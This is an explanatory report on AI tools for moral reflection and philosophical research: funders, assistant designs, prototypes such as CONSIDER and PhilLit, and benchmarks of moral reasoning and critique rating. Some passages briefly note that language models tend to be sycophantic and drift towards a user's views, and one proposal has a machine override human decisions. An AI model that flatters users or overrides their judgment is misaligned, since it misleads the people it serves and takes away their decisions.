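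It selected proposals by how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve high-stakes decisions. Evidence that a similar method had worked on a similar task would help an applicant. Forecasters can easily supply such evidence using measures like the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. An applicant with a tool for thinking about the moral standing of AI has no equivalent measure.

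Coefficient Giving considered the risk that its grants would speed up AI capabilities in general. It concluded that the net effect would probably be good because the grants were modest and focused on particular uses.

Coefficient Giving had hoped to spend $8–10 million on the programme, but scaled it back before making the grants. It stopped accepting proposals on February 7, 2026, and announced on February 25 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals, but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund closed on March 30, though Coefficient Giving continues to make its most important forecasting grants through other funds.

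### Forethought's list of things to build

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) is meant to give builders ideas. The series describes 19 technologies in five groups:

- "collective epistemics", such as tools that trace a claim to its source or track how reliable a speaker has been;
- "angels-on-the-shoulder", which help individuals make decisions and include deep briefing and reflection scaffolding;
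- "strategic awareness", such as forecasting and scenario planning;
- "coordination tech", such as automated negotiation and software that introduces people who ought to know each other;
- "assurance and privacy", such as systems that check whether parties are keeping an agreement without revealing their secrets.

Several of the 19 could affect how people act on their values. A "guardian angel", for instance, would warn someone who was about to do something they might regret. But only reflection scaffolding has self-understanding as a central purpose.

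Forethought published the first sketches in January 2026 and the ones on coordination in April. The later work is more cautious. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* calls a general speed-up of coordination technology "somewhat fraught" and asks for projects that take possible harms into account. For example, software that helps a charity find allies could also help companies fix prices.

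The same few people are involved in most of these programmes. Cotton-Barratt announced the essay contest, helped prepare the hackathon's list of ideas, and co-wrote the design sketches. Finnveden attended the hackathon and contributed substantially to Coefficient Giving's call. Stuhlmüller judged the essays and co-hosted the hackathon. This overlap has probably helped the field get started, but it also makes agreement between the programmes weak evidence that their priorities are right.

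### The Cosmos grants

In 2025 the Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists with an interest in philosophy, launched a $1 million grant programme for "truth-seeking" AI with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation. The institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 projects, chosen from hundreds of applications for clarity of purpose, technical feasibility and commitment to truth-seeking. Its *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* adds 20 more, including some from a general track. Each project received $1,000 to $10,000 and had 90 days to produce a prototype.

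These grants are very small. All 47 projects together received at most $470,000, less than the top of the typical range for a single grant under Coefficient Giving's plan. Grants this small can pay for a demonstration, but rarely for a study of whether a tool's users still think better a month later.

Some projects have nevertheless grown. Paul de Font-Reaulx, who had a grant to compare AI persuasion with the effects of human discussion, later co-founded Sophron Research, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Cheng-Wei Hu, who had a grant to turn arguments into interactive diagrams, has a learning app that reached second place on the product-ranking site Product Hunt. Other grantees have published at leading machine-learning conferences. These are signs of activity and popularity, but they don't show that anyone's judgment improved.

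Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* describes the institute's latest and largest group of grantees. The group includes projects on truth-seeking, a "human autonomy" track for projects that help people practise judgment, and a few projects from a philosophy seminar at Oxford.

### Who else is paying in 2026

Cosmos has promised more grant rounds. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme took applications until October 31, 2026. Its grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, but are smaller in the area it calls "Human Empowerment". EA Funds, a philanthropic grantmaker, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which will support forecasting. EA Funds expects only a small minority of the new fund's grants to go to questions such as what a flourishing future would look like. The *AI Philosophy Competition* offers $11,000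 for essays written mainly by AI.

Larger sums are available for human philosophers. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the London School of Economics received $5.3 million from the foundation Good Ventures for a research group on global priorities. The grant is at least eleven times the combined funding of the first 47 Cosmos projects, and it funds research by people rather than tools. The group's philosophers will study, among other things, how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings.

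AI companies play a smaller part in these programmes, and no AI company or government leads any of the 2026 ones described here. Elicit co-hosted the hackathon, and Prime Intellect has helped Cosmos grantees with computing power. OpenAI took a larger role in 2023 with *Democratic Inputs to AI*, a grant programme for involving the public in decisions about AI. One of its grantees worked with the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan.

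### What the projects are for

The three Cosmos lists and the hackathon contain 136 projects. The counts below group them by main purpose, based on their published descriptions.

| Main purpose | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Study or control AI systems | 46 | A benchmark that tests models for deception |
| Help people reason, write or learn, or keep them from depending on AI | 35 | A voice examiner that makes users defend their ideas |
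| Find, check or predict facts | 33 | A browser extension that shows competing evidence |
| Help people reflect on values, or test how AI handles them | 13 | A medical AI that asks about a patient's values before recommending treatment |
| Help groups deliberate or coordinate | 9 | AI delegates that negotiate how to divide a real fund |

The boundaries between categories are rough because most of the descriptions are one line long. Socratic Mirror, for instance, is a "thought partner" that questions its user. It counts here as help with reasoning because its description doesn't mention values, but a user could discuss values with it. Moving about ten borderline projects into the values row would raise its total to 23, or about one in six.

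Only seven of the 13 projects on values are tools that could help a person think about values. They include Squaretable, Oxford's Consider, a chatbot called PAUSE that avoids giving final verdicts on difficult questions, and a journal that prompts people to reflect each night on how they have used AI. The other six test AI systems, for example by checking whether an agent drifts from the priorities its user set, and mostly take the user's values as given.

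However, the share of Cosmos projects that are mainly about values has grown, from none of the 27 in the first group to two of the 20 in the next and ten of the latest 80. Eight of those ten came from the human autonomy track, two from the Oxford seminar, and none from the truth-seeking track, which had 33 projects. Builders seem willing to work on values when a funder asks for it, but they apparently don't take "truth-seeking" to include that work.

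A count of projects also leaves out how much money each receives. The larger programmes lean further towards factual questions: Coefficient Giving expected to favour forecasting, and all three of the Future of Life Foundation's test questions are factual. One likely reason is that funders, like AI developers, find it easier to back work with checkable results. If so, funding meant to correct the imbalance between checkable and uncheckable tasks is partly reproducing it.

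Very little of this money goes towards helping with the part of the vote on the Ohio bill that evidence can't settle. Funders can reasonably reply that better facts improve many decisions about values. A legislator with a clearer picture of the evidence on AI sentience, for example, would be better placed to vote on the bill. Coefficient Giving also argues that the principles of sound reasoning are much the same in every field.

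## How would an AI reflection assistant work?

A reflection assistant takes in a person's account of a decision, and sometimes data about the person, and returns a verdict, a recommendation, a briefing or a question. The choice of output matters more than the software behind it, because it determines how much of the decision is left to the user. Philosophers had worked out three main designs before language models could run them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) compares all three and argues for the Socratic one.

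| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict machine | Facts about the situation and the designer's moral theory | An instruction, or the action itself | The machine |
| Advisor that applies the user's principles | Facts about the situation and the user's own values | A ranked list of options | The user, by accepting or rejecting the advice |
| Socratic assistant | The user's first answer and the reasons for it | Questions, objections and relevant facts | The user, who answers first and has the last word |

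### A machine that reaches the verdict

The philosopher Eric Dietrich makes the most extreme proposal. In *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), he argues that people do get better at being moral, but can't get moral enough for all life on Earth to flourish. According to Lara and Deckers, he blames evolution for this and concludes that moral robots should replace humanity.

The computer scientist James Gips proposed a milder version in which people remain. Lara and Deckers describe it as a machine that overrides or corrects human decisions, while *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a 2024 paper that Giubilini co-wrote, describes its output as suggestions. The idea is attractive because a machine could be impartial and consistent, and could work out what is right without fatigue. It might enforce its decisions directly, for example through a brain implant, or indirectly, through a political system that punished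 people who disobeyed.

One objection is that people disagree about which moral theory the machine should use. Lara and Deckers cite an MIT project that asked more than two million people how a driverless car should act when it can't avoid a crash. The answers varied significantly between cultures. A machine with a fixed theory could also stop moral progress. One built in the nineteenth century might still be enforcing that century's views on slavery and the role of women.

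Lara and Deckers also argue that a computer couldn't respond properly to a morally new situation. They imagine Geoff, who eats mussels and finds unknown animals that look like mussels on a beach. If the animals spoke to Geoff, he might change his mind about cooking them. A computer would still treat them as mussels, because it would rely on features its programmers had specified in advance.

This argument is less convincing now that language models can treat a talking animal differently from a mussel without needing a rule about talking shellfish. Lara and Deckers could reply that moral judgment requires emotional sensitivity, and that the model feels nothing for the animal. That is a reason to deny that the model is a moral agent, but it could give good advice without being one.

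### An advisor that applies the user's own principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from the more modest complaint that people fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who cares about the environment may not know which bin to put an empty cup in so that it gets recycled. An advisor could find out and tell them.

The user would first give the advisor some values, either by stating them directly or by choosing a ready-made set, such as one that Catholic experts had programmed. Many people couldn't describe their moral views in the abstract, so the advisor could also ask what they think is right in various situations and work out rules from the answers. It would then gather facts and rank the options by how well they fit the user's values. If a choice also affected the user's partner, it could take the partner's values into account.

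This advisor is based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all non-moral facts, can hold them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth used the observer to explain what moral statements mean. Giubilini and Savulescu change one important feature by making their advisor's recommendations always conditional. For example, it would tell a user that they ought to go to a certain restaurant if they want to reduce animal suffering, but would never simply tell them to go there.

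Sometimes the advice will be unwelcome. The assistant might tell a user who wants to be as altruistic as possible to give half their income to charity. The user might then give a third instead, or decide that the principle is too demanding to accept. Giubilini and Savulescu see surprising recommendations as an advantage because they push the user towards reflective equilibrium, where the user's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together.

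They would also add "moral filters" that stop the advisor from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. They accept that the filters would give the wrong result in rare cases, for example when stealing would save someone from starvation, but the user could still ignore the advice.

Lara and Deckers object that the user does too little. After entering their values, the user only has to accept or reject each recommendation, without understanding how it follows from those values. If the advisor broke down, the user might decide no better than before. They would also have little reason to question their values. Galatolo and colleagues worry that such an advisor could become an echo chamber for the user's existing views. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* concedes that such designs have disregarded how often people's values change and how often people can't state them.

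These objections are more serious for some decisions than for others. A shopper who wants free-range eggs mainly lacks information, and loses little by deferring to a machine that has it. But a legislator voting on the Ohio bill may be unsure which values to enter.

### A Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers want the user to propose an answer before the machine contributes anything. The assistant would then test that answer in conversation. They give it six functions:

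- checking factual claims, with questions such as "What makes you think that?";
- pointing out words that have more than one meaning;
- finding contradictions and bad inferences;
- telling the user what the main ethical theories, the law and common opinion imply about the case;
- warning the user when tiredness, hunger or noise might be affecting their judgment;
- helping the user carry out the decision.

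*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) developed the idea further under the name SocrAI. This version would also help users imagine how other people think and feel, without requiring them to care. Lara admits that many users won't enjoy having a machine challenge their beliefs, and that those who persist will probably already value an examined life. It might help that SocrAI, unlike Socrates in some of Plato's dialogues, would have no doctrine of its own to lead them to.

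An assistant probably cannot be neutral in this way. Volkman and Gabriels point out in *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) that checking whether a judgment is ethically plausible already brings in some moral content. One of Lara and Deckers' sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?", which would have put pressure on an early opponent of slavery. Even the demand for consistency is a value, as Lara and Deckers acknowledge when they argue against verdict machines. They note that someone who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error.

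A slight bias in the questions could matter a lot, because Lara and Deckers expect a well-designed assistant to influence people more than any human adviser could. Galatolo and colleagues criticize them for not explaining what patterns of reasoning the assistant should follow.

### One decision, three assistants

Suppose Ruth approves expenses at a small company. She finds three claims from a colleague, Colin, for dinners with a client who was apparently abroad at the time. Colin covered for Ruth when she was ill last year, and he has just taken out a mortgage. She doesn't know whether to report him.

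She first describes the problem to a verdict machine that runs on a utilitarian theory. It estimates the cost to the company, the chance that Colin will do it again, and the harm to his family if he loses his job, then tells her to report him by Friday. Ruth replies that Colin is a friend. The machine answers that it has already counted the effects on their friendship, and that friendship has no weight beyond those effects. She asks whether she could talk to him first. It recalculates, finds that a warning would give Colin time to hide the evidence, and repeats the instruction. Ruth now knows what one theory implies, but the conversation gives her no way to question the theory. A machine that gave more weight to duties between friends might have told her just as confidently to warn him.

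The advisor that applies her principles begins by asking Ruth what matters to her. She puts honesty first, loyalty second and her own job third. The advisor then ranks three options: tell Colin what she has found and give him a week to correct the claims, report him now, or approve the claims and say nothing. Ruth dreads talking to Colin, so she asks why silence comes last. The advisor explains that she would have to approve claims she believes are false. When she moves loyalty to the top of her list, the advisor ranks silence first. Ruth might take this as permission, or she might notice that she has rearranged her principles to get the answer she wanted and start to wonder what she really believes. The advisor's design leaves room for this kind of reflection but does little to encourage it.

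The Socratic assistant asks what Ruth thinks she should do. She says she should keep quiet because it's none of her business. It asks what she means by that, since approving expenses is her job. Ruth admits her real reason is that Colin was kind to her. The assistant asks whether she would keep quiet for someone who had never helped her. She wouldn't, so it asks why a favour should change how she treats a false claim. After some thought, Ruth says she owes Colin a warning but not a lie. The assistant then asks how she knows the client was abroad. She had looked at an old calendar entry and hadn't considered that someone else from the client's firm might have come to dinner. The assistant also mentions that it is past midnight. Ruth decides to check the receipts in the morning and then speak to Colin, and the assistant helps her plan what to say.

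Ruth ends up close to the option that the advisor had ranked first, but she can now explain why she chose it. The example favors the Socratic assistant, though, because its questions happen to be good ones. The other two assistants could also have checked the calendar if their designers had given them access to it. A Socratic assistant has to stop asking questions when the user needs a fact. If company rules required Ruth to report suspected fraud within 24 hours, for example, it would need to tell her immediately, not after six questions.

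### What the tools would need to know about the user

The philosophers wrote little about how an assistant would get the information it needs. Forethought's January 2026 sketches go into more detail. The sketches most relevant to decisions are deep briefing, reflection scaffolding and guardian angels, though others cover content feeds and learning tools.

Deep briefing would run only when a user asked for it. Besides talking to the user, it would search their email and other files they had given it access to. In Ruth's case, it might find the company's fraud policy and the client's travel dates. It would then estimate how much power each interested party has, generate several options, look for weak points in each, and compare the options from different perspectives. The brief would set out the best options, and Ruth could click on a section for more detail.

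Forethought sees two main difficulties. Much of what matters in a real decision, such as how Ruth's manager reacted to the last complaint, is hard to put into words. Language models also do worse when the right answer depends on unusual details than they do in standard situations. Forethought thinks that early versions could still be useful, because people would check the analysis and make the final judgment themselves.

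Reflection scaffolding would need more personal data. It might read a user's journal and calendar, listen to voice notes and, with permission, use video to detect emotions. From these it would build a "psychological map" of facts and guesses about the person, which it would encrypt and store on the user's device. The user and the system would agree on the kind of help the user wanted. During a conversation, the system would do most of its reasoning without showing it to the user, and interject only when this seemed likely to help. It might ask Ruth whether she wants to protect Colin or only thinks she should want to. Later it could check how the decision had turned out.

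If the system detected a mental health crisis, it would refer the user to expert help, because Forethought doesn't intend the tool for such cases. Forethought expects that a moderately useful version wouldn't be hard to build, and suggests training early versions on data on how professionals would handle each step. A harder problem is that the people with the most fixed beliefs may gain the most from this kind of questioning and be the least willing to try it.

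A guardian angel would act without being asked. It would monitor messages, changes to documents, and even recent keystrokes, keeping the data on the user's device where possible. One set of detectors would look for risks, such as a legal problem or a leak of private information. Another would look for signs that the user was tired, rushed or upset. If Ruth began an angry email to the whole office about Colin, the system could choose from a range of responses:

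1. do nothing;
2. show a small visual cue that she could open or ignore;
3. ask a gentle question;
4. give an explicit warning with its reasons;
5. alert someone she trusts, if she had turned that option on.

It might also offer to rewrite the email or hold it until morning. Forethought thinks that every part of this is possible now, but that combining the parts would be a major software project and the result might be expensive to run. The assistant would also have to be very reliable, since people will switch it off if it keeps interrupting them for no good reason.

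A small prototype shows how hard it is to time questions well. *Felt but Not Seen*, by Abraham and Čučkov, describes a writing tool they presented at a workshop in April 2026. The tool never writes text for the writer. It tracks typing and treats long pauses, repeated deletions and avoidance of a section as possible signs of doubt. It may then ask whether the writer is avoiding a section because the argument isn't clear yet. The writer can reply once, and the tool then ends the exchange with a closing thought to prevent a long chat.

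Early versions stepped in when the writer hadn't typed for a fixed period, so they interrupted people who had paused to think. The limit of one reply made this worse, because the writer couldn't correct the mistake. Abraham and Čučkov also found that monitoring how someone writes feels more intrusive than reading what they wrote. A guardian angel would face both problems across everything a person does on a computer.

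### CONSIDER and the machine-made opponent

Researchers have begun to turn these ideas into software. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* proposes an advisor that combines several language models. CONSIDER, the Oxford prototype, also divides the work among several AI agents, but it is meant to give the user an opponent.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built it for "radical moral disagreements", such as those over abortion and immigration. In these disputes, each side may have a coherent set of values that the other rejects, and people often take an opposing view as an attack on who they are. Many avoid the subject because an argument could lose them friends or damage their reputation, risks that don't arise when arguing with a machine.

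The design follows John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons in *On Liberty* for taking opposing views seriously. The other side may be right. It may be wrong but hold part of the truth. Even if it is entirely wrong, arguing with it helps people understand the reasons for their own beliefs and keeps those beliefs from becoming "dead dogma". Neither side has to move towards the middle to gain these benefits, which matters because Hohnen-Ford and colleagues doubt that radical disagreements have a principled middle.

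A session has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why they believe it and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. A separate agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including their values, the commitments they won't give up, the claims they would make, and their main reason for rejecting the user's view.
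4. Another agent argues with the user from that profile.
5. Further models analyse the transcript. They identify points of agreement and disagreement, assess how willing the user was to admit uncertainty, and show which moral concerns came up most.

Suppose a user wants less immigration because they think it lowers the wages of poor workers. The opponent's profile might centre on the equal worth of people born elsewhere. In the fourth stage, the agent would try to find out what the two sides disagree about. If the user would change their mind on learning that immigration doesn't lower wages, the disagreement is about a fact. If not, it may be about how much a country owes to foreigners.

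The profile has to exist before the argument starts because language models tend to be sycophantic. Without it, the agent might gradually adopt the user's wording and assumptions, and end up defending just the opposite of the user's view instead of a position someone actually holds.

The profile of the opposing view may still be inaccurate, because nobody who holds that view checks it, although the user does check the summary of their own. Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believed them, not just second-hand. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that language models may draw on a narrow range of moral views while appearing to offer many.

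As a further safeguard, the prototype's arguing agent is instructed to ask questions and reflect the user's reasoning back to them, so that the exchange doesn't become a fight. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues present CONSIDER as preparation for talking to people, not a replacement for it. They recommend that later versions detect distress and make the argument less intense, but the current one doesn't do this. It also can't search the web, and it is instructed to explore a user's factual claims without necessarily disputing them, so a false claim could pass unchallenged.

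Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026, and their discussion produced a list of seven risks. Besides the narrow range of views, users might:

- come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people;
- let the system's summaries replace their own way of thinking about their values;
- become more entrenched because the challenge feels like an attack;
- treat the conversation as a contest to win;
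- suffer distress, especially if they already have mental health problems.

The last risk is that the tool might encourage people to expect a technical solution to a social problem.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues present CONSIDER as a prototype. They didn't measure whether people understood their own values better after using it, but they propose controlled experiments and longer studies to find out.

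### Testing the models

All of these tools depend on a language model that can reason about moral problems and keep to its assigned role. Researchers have tested each ability separately.

In 2025, Galatolo and colleagues published AMAeval, a benchmark that tests how well models reason from a general value to a particular case in two steps. In one example, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model first has to turn a value, such as sanctity, into a rule for this situation, such as upholding the sanctity of life. It then has to work out whether helping the patient would break that rule.

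OpenAI models generated the cases and the sample reasoning, and people with at least graduate-level education rated that reasoning. The benchmark tests whether a model's judgments match those ratings. It also has the model write its own reasoning, which a small AI classifier grades.

Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 openly available models. The best, Qwen 2.5-32B, scored 62.19 overall, and the worst scored 24.53. The score combines several measures and subtracts a penalty for poor ratings, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers. Larger models usually did better, but in three of the four model families the largest did worse than the second largest.

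All the models did worse at deriving a rule than at applying one. Qwen 2.5-32B matched 39% of the human ratings for deriving rules and 71% for applying them. Part of this gap comes from the format, because raters had five possible answers for the first task and only two for the second. But when the model wrote its own reasoning and the classifier passed or failed it, the pass rates still differed, at 70% for deriving rules and 97% for applying them.

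The classifier behind those pass rates matched the human ratings in only 75% of test cases on each task, so a 97% pass rate doesn't mean that 97% of the reasoning was sound. Galatolo and colleagues also left out closed models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the results are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, tested the role instead. They instructed five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to adopt one of four personas. The Socratic persona asked probing questions, the "guardian angel" gave emotional support, and the rational counsellor analysed costs and principles. The "virtue exemplar" combined all three approaches. (The guardian angel here is only a conversational style and has nothing to do with Forethought's tool.)

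Five models each responded to six dilemmas in each of four personas. In one dilemma, similar to Ruth's, an employee discovers serious financial fraud and fears retaliation for reporting it. Over three turns, a researcher presented the problem, then expressed distress or raised an objection, and finally asked what the model would choose in the user's place. The study's N = 360 is the number of model replies, not human participants.

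Raters scored the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for the user's autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge, and rapport. Wu and colleagues then multiplied each persona's average by a "balance" score, which was lower when a persona did well on some qualities and badly on others.

| Persona | Average score | Balance | Final score |
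|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.950 | 0.773 | 4.599 |
| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 0.822 | 4.864 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.022 | 0.777 | 3.125 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | 0.951 | 5.363 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the virtue exemplar is the best persona overall. They recommend using it by default, but switching to the guardian angel in a crisis and to the Socratic persona when a user wants to explore their values.

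The overall ranking depends heavily on the balance score. The final score works out to the average minus the standard deviation, a measure of how much a persona's scores vary across the six qualities. With no penalty for variation, the Socratic persona comes first. Subtracting a quarter of the standard deviation puts the guardian angel first, and subtracting all of it puts the virtue exemplar first. Wu and colleagues give no evidence that users need an assistant to be equally good at all six. The virtue exemplar also had an advantage because its instructions were to balance the strengths of the other personas.

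The ratings have weaknesses too. Two people scored about 20% of the conversations and agreed fairly well, but the lead researcher scored the rest alone. The transcripts didn't name the persona, but a rater could easily recognise a reply full of probing questions as Socratic. No real users took part, so the ratings don't measure whether the replies helped anyone think.

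## What can AI research assistants do for philosophers?

Philosophers can use language models for parts of their research without asking them to settle the research question. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a prize-winning entry in the 2024 essay contest, Noichl doubted that models like the best then available could produce interesting philosophy on their own, but argued that they could already help organise the literature. Models can also raise objections to a draft and check whether a set of claims is consistent. AI is better suited to these tasks than to answering moral questions, because a philosopher can check the output by looking up a paper, testing an objection against the argument, or following a proof.

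### Finding and summarising the literature

Philosophers sometimes miss a whole field of relevant work. Ethan Landes works on conceptual engineering, which studies how people could improve the concepts they use. *When Philosophers Reinvent The Wheel* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how he discovered that sociolinguists, who study language in society, had covered similar ground about 50 years earlier. Conceptual engineers had worked for a decade without that research. A keyword search can easily miss such work because another field may use different words for the same idea.

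Himmelreich and Meyer, in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, announced a tool for this problem in February 2026. PhilLit runs on Anthropic's Claude and works roughly as follows:

1. The user enters a topic or a research question.
2. PhilLit searches three philosophy sources (PhilPapers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*) and four general research databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv).
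3. It compares each item's title, author, journal, volume, page numbers and year with database records, and removes any detail it can't confirm.
4. It writes an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised around the main debates and positions, with an annotated bibliography.

The software is free, but a review costs $9 to $13 on average for users who pay Anthropic by usage. Himmelreich and Meyer want philosophers to do more research, not publish more, and they don't want people to paste the overview into a paper.

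The third step should prevent invented references but leave some gaps, such as a missing volume number. However, it only checks bibliographic details. The overview might cite a paper correctly but claim that it defends a theory the paper describes only to reject. It might also omit the most important paper on the topic, and a user new to the field would have no way of knowing.

Tests of other AI search tools suggest that omissions are a problem. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared results from four widely available tools with a librarian's list. When the requests were in ordinary language, the tools often returned too few papers, made errors in the records, and had little overlap with the list. Structured queries, which combine search terms with words like AND and OR, produced more records that Kudelka could check, but the same search could still return different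 papers when repeated. In comparisons summarised by the AI Search Evidence Wiki, Elicit's results contained a higher proportion of relevant papers than conventional searches for research reviews, but missed more of the relevant papers overall. A tool like that is fine for finding a few good papers to start with, but it could easily have missed the field Landes needed to find.

Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't know how good PhilLit's reviews are. They planned two validation studies, which still needed ethics approval in February. In one, philosophers would run PhilLit on topics they already know well and assess its accuracy, coverage and usefulness. In the other, people would give feedback on reviews that others had generated. Neither study appears to have reported results by early December 2026. PhilLit is meant for philosophers who wouldn't notice if a review missed a paper, so experts,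 who would notice, are the right people to test it.

A dispute between two ethics journals, described in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* (Gibson, 2026), shows the risk of leaving references unchecked. In August 2025, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article criticising the Enhanced Games, a sports competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs. In March 2026, Ognjen Arandjelović argued in *Bioethics* that some of the article's references were fabricated and that others didn't support its claims. He took both as signs of AI involvement. Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, wrote that his publisher's automated reference check would have stopped the article before peer review.

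An automated check can catch a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, but it's harder to catch a real paper that doesn't support the claim, because someone has to read it. The dispute concerns one article, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But Schuklenk's journal has also received at least ten submissions with strong evidence of machine-generated content, according to Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*. The submissions often listed false university affiliations, and Schuklenk suspected that somebody was testing the journal's defences.

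A philosopher who uses PhilLit therefore still has to read the papers that matter and ask a specialist what is missing. Himmelreich and Meyer agree that the reading is still necessary, and call PhilLit's output a starting point. Some philosophers who commented on their announcement objected to the whole idea because they see finding and reading papers as part of philosophy rather than a chore that comes before it.

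### Raising objections to a draft

A language model will produce objections to almost any argument, and a writer can have it criticise a draft over several rounds. The writer first asks the model to restate the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, and corrects any misreading. The model then gives its strongest objection to each premise. After revising the draft, the writer starts a new conversation, because a sycophantic model might otherwise praise the changes it had just suggested, and gives the model the new draft with a list of the objections already answered. The writer can stop when the model only repeats earlier objections.

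Suppose a philosopher argues that only beings that can suffer can be wronged, that language models can't suffer, and that nobody can therefore wrong a language model. In the first round, the AI assistant objects that breaking a promise to a dead person may wrong them, although the dead can't suffer. The philosopher changes the first premise to cover any being that can suffer at some point in its existence. In the second round, the assistant points out that the argument now needs a stronger second premise, that a language model will never be able to suffer, and the draft only covers today's models. The first revision created this problem, so a single round of objections wouldn't have exposed it.

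Some software automates this process. Claudistotle's *Philosophy Research, Automated* describes a plugin that writes whole papers and puts them through simulated peer review.

A typical failure is to raise the standard objections and miss the one that readers care about most. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* describes an informal experiment in which Kelly Truelove asked ChatGPT to predict how philosophers would respond to the PhilLit announcement. ChatGPT predicted worries about misleading summaries, hidden biases and graduate students losing skills. These predictions were reasonable, but it didn't foresee how many commenters would say that handing over the reading defeats the purpose of being a philosopher. This was one attempt, and a more careful prompt might have produced a better prediction.

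A model can also make a bad objection that sounds good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) collects 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human raters gave each critique an overall score and also scored it from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including whether it attacked something central to the text, how successful the attack was, and whether its claims were correct.

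The dataset depends on the idea that people can agree more easily about the quality of an argument than about its conclusion. For example, a supporter and an opponent of utilitarianism might agree that a problem about infinite amounts of happiness is no objection to a version of the theory that covers only finite amounts.

One of the texts tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

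1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The dataset includes a plausible-sounding but bad critique, which is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone could accept it and still think she is completely wrong about Bertie. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it for finding a hidden "ought".

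A better critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same raters scored this critique between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques object to a hidden moral premise, but only this one identifies the right premise.

Cooper and colleagues say this mistake is fairly typical, because the model reached the wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models worked examples made them reason more carefully and avoid some of these errors.

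Another test measured how well models could rank two critiques of the same text. A model lost more points for a wrong ranking when the human scores were further apart. GPT-5 had the lowest average loss, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. o3-pro scored 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090, but the margins of error are too large to say which of the three was best.

Newer and larger models generally did better, which suggests that models get better at judging arguments as they become more capable overall. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy. None of the models tested is newer than 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

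Even in 2025, the best model was not far behind a human colleague at rating critiques. On a measure that combines several of the ratings, GPT-5 differed from the main rater, Emery Cooper, by an average of 0.208, while a second human rater differed by 0.139. But Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so a model's score partly reflects how much it agrees with one person. Models could also score well by recognising writing styles, since the researchers' long critiques were almost always strong and the models' were often weak.

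In a test on 52 critiques, the raters themselves needed seven or eight hours of meetings to get down to three large disagreements about scores. Before the meetings, Emery Cooper had also rechecked most of her ratings with the best models' judgments available. Rechecking seemed to help much more than the models' judgments did.

A philosopher should therefore recheck each objection before revising anything. A good test of the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument is to ask whether someone could accept the first premise and still deny that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. They could, so the objection fails. Colleagues can help too. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) criticises philosophers who have two dozen colleagues to talk to but prefer to work alone with a chatbot.

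### Checking whether claims are consistent

People can hold several moral views that each seem right but can't all be true. Consider these three:

1. If a child would have a miserable life, people have a duty not to have that child.
2. If a child would have a happy life, people still have no duty to have that child.
3. If a child's future misery creates a duty not to have it, then a child's future happiness creates a duty to have it.

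The first and third claims together imply that people have a duty to have happy children, which contradicts the second. But any two of the claims are consistent, as the table shows by listing every possibility.

| Does future misery create a duty not to have the child? | Does future happiness create a duty to have the child? | Which claims are true? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 and 3 |
| Yes | No | 1 and 2 |
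| No | No | 2 and 3 |
| No | Yes | Only 3 |

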